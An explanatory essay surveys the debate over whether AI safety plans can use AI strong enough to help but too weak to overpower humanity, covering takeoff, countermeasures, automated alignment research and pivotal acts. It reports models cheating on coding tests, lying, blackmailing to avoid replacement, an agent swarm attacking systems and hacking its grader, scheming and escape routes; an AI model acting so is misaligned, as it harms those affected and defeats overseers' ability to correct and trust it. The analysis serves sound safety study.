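# Can safety plans rely on AI that is strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous?

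## What the question asks

Companies that build artificial intelligence expect to make systems far more capable than any person, and many researchers think people could lose control of such systems. Several plans for avoiding this depend on a period when AI is strong enough to do much of the safety work but still too weak to overpower the people using it. Researchers disagree about whether such a period will come, how long it would last, and whether anyone would recognise it while it was happening.

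The question grew out of arguments about *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. From then until about 2022, the argument was mostly about how sudden takeoff would be. By 2026 it had turned to *pacing*, which means deliberately delaying when developers build AI of a given capability. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* laid out a scenario in which humanity puts off superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) until 2040. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the AI company Anthropic had delayed a training run.

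### Why AI could be dangerous, and why plans turn to it for help

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on examples and tasks. Whatever goals the model ends up with are a by-product of training, not something the developers write in directly. These goals may differ from the intended ones, and tests may not reveal the difference. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

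A mistaken goal can cause trouble without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to shut the system down, so an AI pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to gain power and resist correction. Engineers can find and repair this fault in a weak system, but nobody can repair it in a system strong enough to defeat their attempts.

In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that take actions on computers by themselves) attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

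In a March 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses two feedback loops to explain why people might look to AI for help with a problem that AI creates. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build their own successors. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help make the next ones safe. If safety research depends on human labor while capability research does not, capabilities get further and further ahead of safety.

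Carlsmith has in mind help with more than alignment research. AI could also harden the world's software against attack, watch for AI systems operating without permission, run the tests that measure risk, and help rival governments verify that each is keeping to an agreement. Some researchers reject the approach and think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves.

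### The useful level, the danger level and the window

The *frontier* is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, including unreleased systems. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in the frontier's development that meets two conditions. First, frontier AIs are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem, if people can get them to do this work. Second, "disempowering humanity is not an option for these AIs", given people's efforts to restrict their options.

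Each condition sets a threshold. The *useful level* is the capability at which AI can greatly advance safety research or other protective work. The *danger level* is the capability at which AI could overpower humanity if it tried, given the safeguards then in place. The *window* is the range between the two, and it exists only if AI reaches the useful level first.

The danger level concerns what an AI could do, whatever its goals happen to be. Inside the window, even an AI with terrible goals has no route to taking over that offers more than a trivial chance of success. Past the danger level, people depend on the AI choosing not to. That may turn out fine, if the developer got the AI's goals right, but then alignment has to have succeeded already, and much of the window's appeal is that it asks for less. (An AI below the danger level can still do plenty of harm. Breaking into a company's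 servers takes much less than overpowering humanity.)

The useful level is fuzzier, because usefulness comes in degrees. Someone impressed by AI's help with writing and checking code may think the frontier passed it some time ago, while someone waiting for AI to produce new ideas in alignment will put it much higher. Choosing a lower level makes it easier to find a window where AI is useful but not yet dangerous, but it also makes it more doubtful that the work done there would be worth much.

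Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, scores its models on a scale where the useful level is 50 and the danger level is 70. Alder trains three models, nine months apart. Alder-1 scores 40, which is too weak to help much. Alder-2 scores 60, which is in the window between the two levels. Alder-3 scores 80 and could overpower humanity if it tried. Alder therefore has nine months, between finishing Alder-2 and finishing Alder-3, to get safety work out of a model that is both useful and containable.

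Now suppose Alder improves its *countermeasures*, meaning security, oversight and other defences that raise the danger level without changing the AI's abilities. Alder-3's best route to power was to copy itself onto computers outside the company. Alder seals off its network, sets a second AI to watch everything Alder-3 does, and persuades other companies to fix the software flaws that an escaped copy would exploit. These measures raise the danger level from 70 to 85, which puts the unchanged Alder-3 inside the window.

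The danger level can also fall, perhaps to 55 if Alder grows careless and gives its models free access to its systems. Alder-2 would then be above it without having been retrained. Alder can't tell from a capability score which side of the danger level a model is on unless it also knows the state of its defences. Amodei (2026) similarly says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the overall risk depends on the safeguards developers build and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He adds that AI itself is likely to be among the best tools for defence.

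The useful level also varies with the kind of help. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to assist with coordination between rivals at a lower capability than alignment research demands. For Alder, the useful level might be 45 for helping to verify international agreements, 50 for repairing software, and 75 for original alignment research. With the danger level at 70, there is a window for the first two but not for alignment research. But if Alder-2 repairs enough software to help raise the danger level to 85, a window for alignment research opens between 75 and 85, and Alder-3 falls within it. Weaker AI can therefore make stronger AI usable, as long as the help comes in the right order.

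A single scale is a simplification. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay accepted it as a toy model but pointed out that safety depends on much besides capability and that each developer has its own limits. Real systems also have uneven abilities, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A model might be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at judging alignment ideas. Much of the disagreement about the window is about which abilities AI will gain first.

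### Continuity, speed and step size

Alder may never have a model that is strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous. If it does, how long that lasts depends on three properties of AI progress that people often confuse with one another.

Progress is *continuous* when each system is only a little more capable than the one before, and *discontinuous* when there is a jump that earlier systems gave little sign of. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, measures such jumps using a method from the researcher Katja Grace, which counts how many years of past progress it would have taken to produce the same improvement. Say Alder-2 had come out at 75 instead of the expected 60. At Alder's usual rate, that 35-point gain over Alder-1 would have taken almost sixteen months, but it arrived in nine. With the danger level back at 70, Alder would have skipped the window entirely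 and learned of it afterwards. Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety assumes "approximate continuity", which Filan (2025) discussed with one of the people who wrote the approach in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*.

Speed is the amount of progress per month or year, and continuous progress can be very fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though it has no sudden breaks. He was discussing the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

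Many people have unhelpfully called continuous takeoff "slow takeoff". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that continuous progress might well take less calendar time, since AI would be speeding up AI development throughout instead of only near the end. In an example from one of the replies, the first transformatively useful AI takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Progress could be smooth and both could be a long way off, but they might still arrive only a year apart.

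The speed of progress can also change without any jump in level. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. If Alder released models with the same scores as before, but every three months instead of every nine, its time in the window would shrink from nine months to three, even though none of the models would have surprised anyone.

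*Step size* is the gap in capability between one model a developer trains and the next. A step can be large even if it is fully expected. Suppose Alder skips Alder-2, saves up its computing power and goes directly from Alder-1 to Alder-3. Its researchers extend the trend line, predict a score of 80, and get 80. There is no discontinuity in Grace's sense, but Alder never has a model in the window.

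Let *U* be the useful level and *D* the danger level. A developer whose models start below *U* can be sure of landing one in the window between *U* and *D* only if its capability steps are no larger than *D* − *U*. If the frontier advances smoothly at a steady rate *r*, it stays in the window for (*D* − *U*) / *r*. Someone who knows only that progress is continuous can't infer the width of the window, the rate, or how often a particular developer will train a model.

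Alder might be able to cut a large step into smaller ones by saving copies of a model partway through training or by training smaller versions first. A different reply to the post on “slow” takeoff lists this as a separate property, tunability, which means that developers can produce models at every level of capability in between. The reply treats tunability as a weak requirement but notes that some people doubt that even this can be met.

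### What a plan assumes when it relies on the window

A plan that relies on the window makes five assumptions, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The window exists. For the kind of help the plan needs, the useful level comes before the danger level. If Alder's useful level were 75 and its danger level 70, no training schedule would help, though better countermeasures might.

2. The window lasts long enough. Research takes time even when AI does it, because people have to set up experiments, wait for results and decide what to trust. A plan with no means of slowing down depends on whatever time *D*, *U* and the speed of progress happen to allow.

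3. Developers can locate the window. Alder's scale is invented, and a real developer has no such number to read off. It has to infer from tests what its models can do and what its defences can stop. Much depends on *elicitation*, which means getting an AI to show, or to use for its operators, the full ability it has. If the tests draw out only part of what a model can do, the developer may think it is in the window when it has already left.

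4. Developers can hold the frontier there. Alder has to put off Alder-3, and so does every rival able to train something similar, since a model past the danger level is a threat whoever owns it. With pacing, the natural length of the window matters less, and the developer's ability to tell where it stands matters more. Carlsmith sees the window as a salient place to spend a limited capacity for restraint, because AI labour can fill the time that a delay buys.

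5. The work obtained in the window suffices. The AI has to do the work well, people have to be able to tell that it has, and developers have to spend enough computing power on safety when they could be spending it on the next model. The results then have to be good enough for whatever comes after, whether that is a safe way to build AI past the danger level or a lasting agreement not to build it. How much time this would take is in dispute. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

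## The case that weaker AIs can do the safety work first

People who hope to use weaker AIs for safety work usually start with a smaller problem than making a superintelligence safe. They think humans only need to build an AI that is about as good as humans at alignment research (research on how to make AI systems safe), make sure they can trust it, and then get its help with everything harder. This approach is usually called *automated alignment research*.

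### From a blog post to a company plan

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, contains an early version of this argument. His hopes included researchers learning to read an AI's "digital brain" to see what it was aiming at, AIs checking and criticising each other, and "limited AI". For example, a developer might train a system to write the code a particular human would write, instead of whatever code best achieves some goal, which leaves less room for surprising strategies. Karnofsky guessed that unlimited systems would eventually win out, but that limited ones might first do "huge amounts" of alignment research for the systems that came after them. He thought they might also do huge amounts of research on making AI more capable, so leading developers would have to choose to put safety first.

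In the same year Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, called this target the "alignment MVP", after the start-up term "minimum viable product", meaning the simplest product worth shipping. An alignment MVP is an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning its successors. Leike reasoned that people may be unable to find a full solution to alignment unaided, but a researcher who can't come up with a breakthrough might still recognise the best of a million proposals from a model. The AI wouldn't need access to the open internet for this, or have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something useful. Leike admitted that such an AI would probably be good at ordinary machine-learning research too. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2022 alignment plan that the least capable models able to help "might already be too dangerous if not properly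 aligned".

A year later the company committed itself to the idea. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence in stages. To make the first such researcher trustworthy, the team planned to

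- train it with help from other AIs, which would assist people in grading work too hard for them to grade alone, and study how its behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can grade;
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether these methods catch them.

OpenAI gave itself four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), released the same month, Leike discusses the plan and its difficulties.

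The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had ever explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or next to nothing until the last year. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). More people left that summer, including the cofounder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

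The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But it never tested its main idea, because in 2024 nobody had an AI that could do research at a human level. The team's history is evidence about whether companies keep such promises, but it doesn't show whether the plan would work if they did.

The plan continued after the team ended. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a February 2026 interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that "every major AI company has the same safety plan", which is to use AI, once it becomes really dangerous, to figure out how to make AI safe.

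### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith worries about one of his two loops, the one in which AI improves AI. As AI takes over more of the research, a company can apply far more labour to it than human staff could supply, and that labour keeps getting better. In the bad case, this loop quickly makes frontier AI too capable for anyone to handle safely.

In the safety loop, AI helps people get better at building more capable AI safely, judging how dangerous a given step would be, and holding back when it would be too dangerous.

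Carlsmith says the safety loop has to "outpace or restrain" the capability loop. Either the level of AI that people can handle safely must rise at least as fast as the frontier, or people must see the danger in time and stop.

Suppose that AI makes Alder's capability research ten times faster and leaves its safety research at human speed. A safety problem that takes Alder's staff two years to solve used to cost it two years' worth of capability progress. Now its models gain twenty years' worth, at the old rate, before the solution is ready. Alder can hold its models back for most of that time, or it can find a way for AI to speed up the safety research as well. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage very long delays, so he puts much of his hope in the speed-up. (He also points out a cost of holding back. While the frontier stands still, the safety loop gets no stronger helpers either.)

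His strategy for the window has five steps. In the first four, developers get into the window, stay there as long as possible, learn to draw out the AIs' useful abilities, and use the AIs to do a great deal of safety work. The fifth is only the hope that things are "a lot better after that."

Carlsmith acknowledges that this plan is difficult. Getting into the window may take heavy spending on countermeasures, and staying there takes restraint. Stopping there is also riskier than stopping earlier, because the AIs are closer to being able to take over and could advance capabilities very quickly if directed to. He accepts that people have good reason to distrust a plan to race to the edge of danger and stop at the last moment. Earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice.

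If anyone builds superintelligence, developers will eventually have to leave the window. Carlsmith suspects that no set of defences will be enough on its own to contain a superintelligence, partly because people would need superhuman oversight to catch superhuman strategies. He calls the region beyond the window, where people have to rely on what the AIs want, the "spicy zone". People can still use AI help there, as long as they have learned enough by then about shaping what AIs want, and keep learning as AIs become more capable.

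How much safety relies on an AI's motives depends on its options for gaining power. An AI that wants power only slightly and has one risky route to it may well not try. If it has twenty routes, its scruples have to rule out every one. If the routes are also likely to succeed, even a weak desire for power might be enough to make it try. The situation is worse still when a handful of AIs could take over without many others joining in. The work done in the window therefore has something close to a deadline, because people need to know how to give AIs good motives before they build AIs with these options.

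### Why aim for a researcher first

In his next essay, on automating alignment research, Carlsmith compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. Humans could do all the alignment research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, which he defines as AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

He argues that the MVP route works whenever the humans-only route does. If people can build an aligned superintelligence, they can build an alignment MVP, because an aligned superintelligence would be one, and weaker systems that qualify should be no harder to align. They can then use the MVP to help them align a superintelligence. The reverse doesn't follow, because people might be able to build a trustworthy AI researcher but be unable to align a superintelligence without its help.

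This is a good argument for preferring one route to the other, but it doesn't establish that either would work. It also gives little indication of how much difficulty the indirect route avoids. Someone could hold that making a top-level AI researcher safe already involves nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. He grants that an AI that only matched the best humans would so far have sped up the work without adding deeper insight.

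Carlsmith also expects that an AI able to escape human control could do top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. So somebody will probably have AIs that are good enough at this research for at least some time before control is lost. This falls a little short of what the window requires, because the AIs might become good enough only once a takeover is already possible.

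Getting good research out of such an AI depends on being able to tell good research from bad. Some alignment research aims to raise or lower a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Carlsmith thinks much of the rest looks like normal science, where people argue about what an experiment means and then run another one. Humanity has a decent record of judging that kind of work, but a much worse record with what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, without experiments to settle the matter. An example is working out what could go wrong with a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

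Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, since people can check it. Much of that work would go into better ways of checking, such as methods for reading a model's internals and tests of how well people judge hard questions with AI help. People would then use those methods when they ask AIs for conceptual research. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they can reach an alignment MVP without big conceptual advances that no experiment could test.

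The same ordering helps with AIs that might be *scheming*, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while working to gain power for their own ends. If developers can check the results thoroughly and block the AI's other options, they could in principle get useful experiments even from a schemer. Carlsmith thinks the idea of relying on schemers for this work should scare people, and he would do it, if at all, only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming in later models.

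### Greenblatt's handover

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes handing safety research over to AIs. Arguing with sceptics in October 2025, he agreed that humans would find it hard to align a wildly superhuman AI directly, but he thinks they only need to align a far less capable *top-expert AI* that can take over the research. By this he means AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, preferably only just past that level.

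To estimate how much safety work this would make possible, Greenblatt imagined a company with well-aligned AIs of this kind that devotes 20% of its resources to safety and 80% to capabilities. He guessed that the company could run about 3 million person-years of AI labour per year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed. That means 60,000 copies, with 12,000 working on safety. In two months, the safety copies would do the equivalent of about 10,000 top experts working for eight years, and in six months, the equivalent of those experts working for 25 years.

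Greenblatt himself said that these estimates are very uncertain. He argued that anyone who still expects things to go wrong from there probably thinks takeoff is very fast or alignment is very difficult. Someone could also expect failure because they think the research would run short of computing power for experiments, in which case extra thinking time would help less.

The example assumes the AIs are aligned, so a lot depends on how aligned they have to be. Greenblatt wants an AI that isn't scheming and that really tries to do what people intend, even on long, open-ended work that nobody can check properly. He also wants it to stay *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it. An AI that wrote perfect code but told its developers what they wanted to hear about strategy would not be aligned enough, nor would one whose aims drifted as it learned more about itself. He doesn't require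 an AI that has absorbed human values completely and would still hold them after unlimited reflection.

Greenblatt's handover takes place outside the window, since he accepts, almost as a matter of definition, that AIs running all the safety work could take over if they were misaligned. Before then, people can keep weaker AIs under control and have them do a good deal of safety research, though not all of it, to help align the AI that will be handed the job. With Alder's danger level at 70, Alder-2, at 60, helps to align Alder-3, at 80. Alder hands over the safety work only when it has good reason to trust Alder-3's goals.

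Greenblatt gave a fuller account in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026). He would hand the work to an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires. A weaker AI is less likely to scheme, easier to oversee, and less useful to a thief.

Greenblatt argues that a smarter AI would save little time, because the slow part is the months that humans need to make the first handover safe. After that, it hardly matters whether the AI does the remaining work 20 times faster than people or 500 times faster. The handover can also be partial. For instance, humans might keep the big strategic decisions until a later AI is fit to make them.

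The first AI in charge doesn't have to be perfect. If it is aligned and wise enough to make its successor a bit more so, and the successor does the same, each generation should improve on the last. Greenblatt calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, he thinks the AIs would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as a month. But getting that good start is most of the problem. He says that handing over in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time first would be much better.

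### Leike in 2026: unsolved but solvable

By 2026 Leike was working on alignment at Anthropic and was more hopeful than he had ever been. His essay *Alignment is not solved* has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable".

Leike had been nervous a year earlier. Companies were greatly expanding *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks, and some researchers had long feared that this would produce deceptive, power-seeking AI. The first results looked bad. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models from this period would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He wrote his colleagues a worried memo that, by his own account, "didn't age well".

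Leike changed his mind mostly because of a set of automated audits. One AI puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike was struck by how little work it took to stop models from doing things like blackmail. His colleagues wrote some example responses, training prompts and data for the reward system. The measured rate of such behavior fell to roughly zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

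A model might behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being audited. Leike's team checked for this by examining models' internals. For Claude Opus 4.5, they found that one set of training data was making the model much more suspicious of tests, and they removed that data. The finished model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He doesn't vouch for other companies' models. The newest models he discusses date from late 2025, before the attacks by OpenAI's agent swarm.

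Leike's other reason for hope is that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly", he writes. People can still read and understand what such a model does, because alignment research is their own field. He expects it to arrive through a series of small improvements to the models that Anthropic already uses for much of its research, so the company can adjust its safeguards as it goes.

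Leike admits that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", while they can follow what models are doing. They have made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where it is difficult to say what a good answer looks like, despite working on them for much of 2025. Alignment research is one of these tasks. He proposes scoring the parts of the research that people can score. For the rest, AIs could try many ideas, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, and then repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Even if people still had to make the judgement calls, he thinks automating the engineering would let them get far more done.

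One reply to *Alignment is not solved* argues that this may not be enough. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and catch one another's, but thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Repeating an experiment might not catch such a mistake, though it would catch a result that was due to chance. An AI also makes dozens of smaller judgement calls whenever it writes a program or picks which results to plot, far too many for people to check.

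### What has to be true

Carlsmith's comparison of the two routes relies mostly on logic, but nearly all the rest of the case depends on empirical claims, some of which can't be tested in advance.

The need for AI help depends on how fast AI improves. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, that once AIs match the top human experts at AI research, he expects roughly four or five years of progress in one year. If he is right, safety research done at human speed can't keep up. The plan would still be possible but less necessary if progress were much slower, and weaker AIs would have little time to do the safety work if it were much faster.

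The helper AIs also have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable. In the October 2025 exchange, Greenblatt put the chance of scheming at around 40% for AIs good enough to take over safety research, if developers made no special effort to prevent it. He thought fairly ordinary methods and experiments could lower that chance, but said he would be sceptical of anyone who put the overall risk of this approach below 3%. Researchers can study scheming in today's models, but a successful schemer would pass their tests.

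People also have to be able to judge the work, and there is some early encouragement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Greenblatt thinks basic methods of using AI to help oversee AI have worked better than he expected, even though less effort went into them than he had hoped. But evidence from experimental research doesn't settle how well people will judge conceptual research.

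Research at the level of the best humans also has to be enough to reach a safe superintelligence. Leike reasons that if humans could work out how to do this, so could an AI that is as good as they are. But nobody can test in advance whether humans could. Carlsmith allows that even unlimited research at this level might not be enough, in which case people would have to leave superintelligence unbuilt or find a way to enhance human minds first.

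Finally, the case assumes that companies and governments will commit enough resources to the work. There is more past evidence on this premise than on the others. Greenblatt's imagined company puts 20% of its resources into safety and gets decades of research in a few months. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety, but Kahn's sources say the team never received close to that much.

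## The case that any AI strong enough to help is already dangerous

Using weaker AIs for safety work makes sense only if they become useful before they become dangerous. In a long 2022 list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that AI will become dangerous before it can give any help that would really matter. He wrote that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which alignment ideas work. But he doesn't expect them to get retries, and he thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could protect them while they work on the problem.

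### The argument against weak pivotal acts

A *pivotal act* is a single action, done with AI, that ends the danger of someone else building an uncontrolled AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He says he doesn't recommend this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take. He also says there are no *weak* pivotal acts, meaning ones an AI could carry out while it was still "passively safe" (too weak to be a threat whatever its goals).

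He spread his reasons over several items in the list. Put in order, they go roughly like this:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, others can too. Yudkowsky guessed that there would be five more within two years.
2. Unless something stops them all, one of them will build such an AI and lose control of it. A developer that keeps its own AI weak and harmless doesn't stop anybody else.
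3. People can't stop everyone by themselves. If they could, they could do it now, without waiting for AI.
4. The AI therefore has to do something that people couldn't have worked out how to do, against opponents who have similar technology and don't want to be stopped.
5. An AI that can do this could also overpower the people using it.
6. So any AI that can end the danger is past the danger level itself, and using it is safe only if its developers have already got its goals right.

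Yudkowsky argues that an AI strong enough to help would also be dangerous, because abilities carry over from one task to another. His example is that nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He also doesn't think people could make the AI safe by vetting its plans, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be weaker than they are at that kind of planning. One commenter on the list added that a company using an AI to break through all its rivals' defences would have much the same defences itself, so the AI could presumably break through those too.

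This argument is convincing for an AI that has to attack rivals, but less so for one that does protective work people welcome. An AI that repairs a hospital's software doesn't have to break in, because the hospital gives it access.

The claim that people can't stop everyone without AI's help is also open to doubt. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, asks governments to halt work on superintelligence, a way to end the danger without AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that restraint by all the big developers would only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. But if a worldwide halt is possible, people may be close to achieving it, and a weak AI might give them the remaining help they need.

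### Many small improvements instead of one act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that no weak AI could do the whole job, but he objects to the conclusion that one developer should plan to do it with a strong one. He argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has an AI that powerful. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them and who can then help bring in regulation. A company that planned to attack its rivals would frighten them into racing harder. It would also have to hire people willing to carry out such an attack, who might one day turn on their employer.

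In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines an "AI immune system". The internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Imposing this system on the world would be a pivotal act if one company did it. Critch would rather have many governments and companies each build a part of it.

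The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk without any single decisive action, by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing evidence that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" in the economy. This free energy is the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Christiano also points out that a company powerful enough to shut down every rival could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence.

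Much of Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about timing. Christiano expects AI to get gradually better at improving AI, with no threshold where progress suddenly accelerates. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He doesn't expect AIs to hide their abilities until they are ready to strike, because training favours the ones that do impressive things. He also thinks that before an AI can build molecular machines, a weaker one will do something slightly less impressive, and that it will already have changed the world by the time the stronger one arrives.

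Suppose that burning all the GPUs takes an AI that scores 90 on Alder's scale, and the danger level is 70. Suppose also that ten smaller jobs, such as repairing software, testing models and checking that companies keep to an agreement, each take an AI that scores 55. Alder-2 scores 60, so it can do all ten. If the ten jobs together prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled AI, nobody needs an AI that scores 90.

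Some of the work may not break down like this. In a comment under Critch's follow-up, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague". Another commenter pointed out that computers would have to do most of the monitoring, since there would be too much for people to do. A far more capable AI could probably hack a monitoring system that was complicated enough to recognise rogue AIs and open to regular updates. So even if a 55 could do nine of the ten jobs, the tenth might take a 90.

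*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* similarly says that an "AI defense system" would still require an aligned AI capable enough to be used in it. It uses that term instead of "pivotal act" because nobody knows what form the protection would take. Sharing the work among many institutions doesn't by itself make the hardest part easier.

Still, Critch and Christiano have found a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, because he assumes that an AI has to overcome everyone else's resistance. If companies accept inspection and governments pass laws, most of the power comes from institutions that already have it, and the AI only has to supply labour and evidence. Whether the plan works then depends mostly on politics. One commenter on Critch's first essay said that people who favour pivotal acts are mostly just pessimistic about persuading institutions, and that "'Humanity should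 do X' is not a plan." Critch claims only that working through institutions is safer and more practical than acting alone, and he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky asks whether a weak AI could end the danger, while Christiano asks whether it could help enough to make the next stage go better. A window in which AI is strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous requires only the kind of help Christiano describes. Even if Yudkowsky is right that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning nothing a weak AI could do to end the danger, an AI could still greatly advance safety work without being able to overpower anyone.

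### An AI that understands its own goals

Better software and better laws may give us more time, but building an AI past the danger level safely requires alignment research. One of the sceptics Greenblatt argued with in October 2025 had written in an essay that no safe AI could do this research.

The essay starts from Greenblatt's thought experiment, in which AIs that outperform the top human experts take over the safety research. It estimates a chance of about 60% that AIs this capable could take over the world, given their speed and numbers. It also gives a probability of more than 90% that an AI smart enough to solve alignment for people would be smart enough to wonder why it should.

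An AI strong enough to help would very probably find out if its goals differed from its developers' goals. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and gaps that the AI has to resolve. It couldn't get anything done if it asked a human about every trade-off, so it would have to judge which ones were important enough to ask about. An AI that does this well is good at working out what a set of competing aims adds up to, and it could do the same with its own aims. It would also be spending the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want and what follows from that.

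The essay doubts that weaker AIs offer a way around this. Even if some AI could solve alignment without being able to defeat humanity or design a successor that could, developers would have to hit a narrow range of capability with imprecise tools, and the leading companies would go straight past that range in pursuit of more. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also doubts that there will be a period when AI is strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous, for a reason that doesn't depend on AIs rebelling. It expects no gap between the arrival of expert-level AI researchers and the large-scale use of powerful AI agents.

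One reply to the essay pointed out that plans for using misaligned AIs usually assume that people can get good work out of them even if the AIs know they are misaligned. The author answered that any AI able to solve alignment could probably also escape control, but described this as a suspicion and left the argument for later.

Greenblatt agreed that such AIs would understand their own motives, but asked why the essay assumed those motives would be bad. The author replied that the assumption is part of the plan, because anyone who could build a powerful AI with the right goals wouldn't need one to solve alignment. That reply works only if making an expert-level researcher trustworthy is about as hard as making a superintelligence trustworthy. Greenblatt thinks the first may be much easier. The author thinks the two problems are nearly the same, because nobody knows how to give even a weak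 AI a chosen set of goals, and anyone who learned how would have to understand minds so deeply that most of the knowledge would also apply to a superintelligence.

The dispute was partly about what "aligned" means. The author used it for an AI that acts entirely on human values and would still do so after thinking them over. Greenblatt used it for an AI that meets the much weaker standard he requires before a handover.

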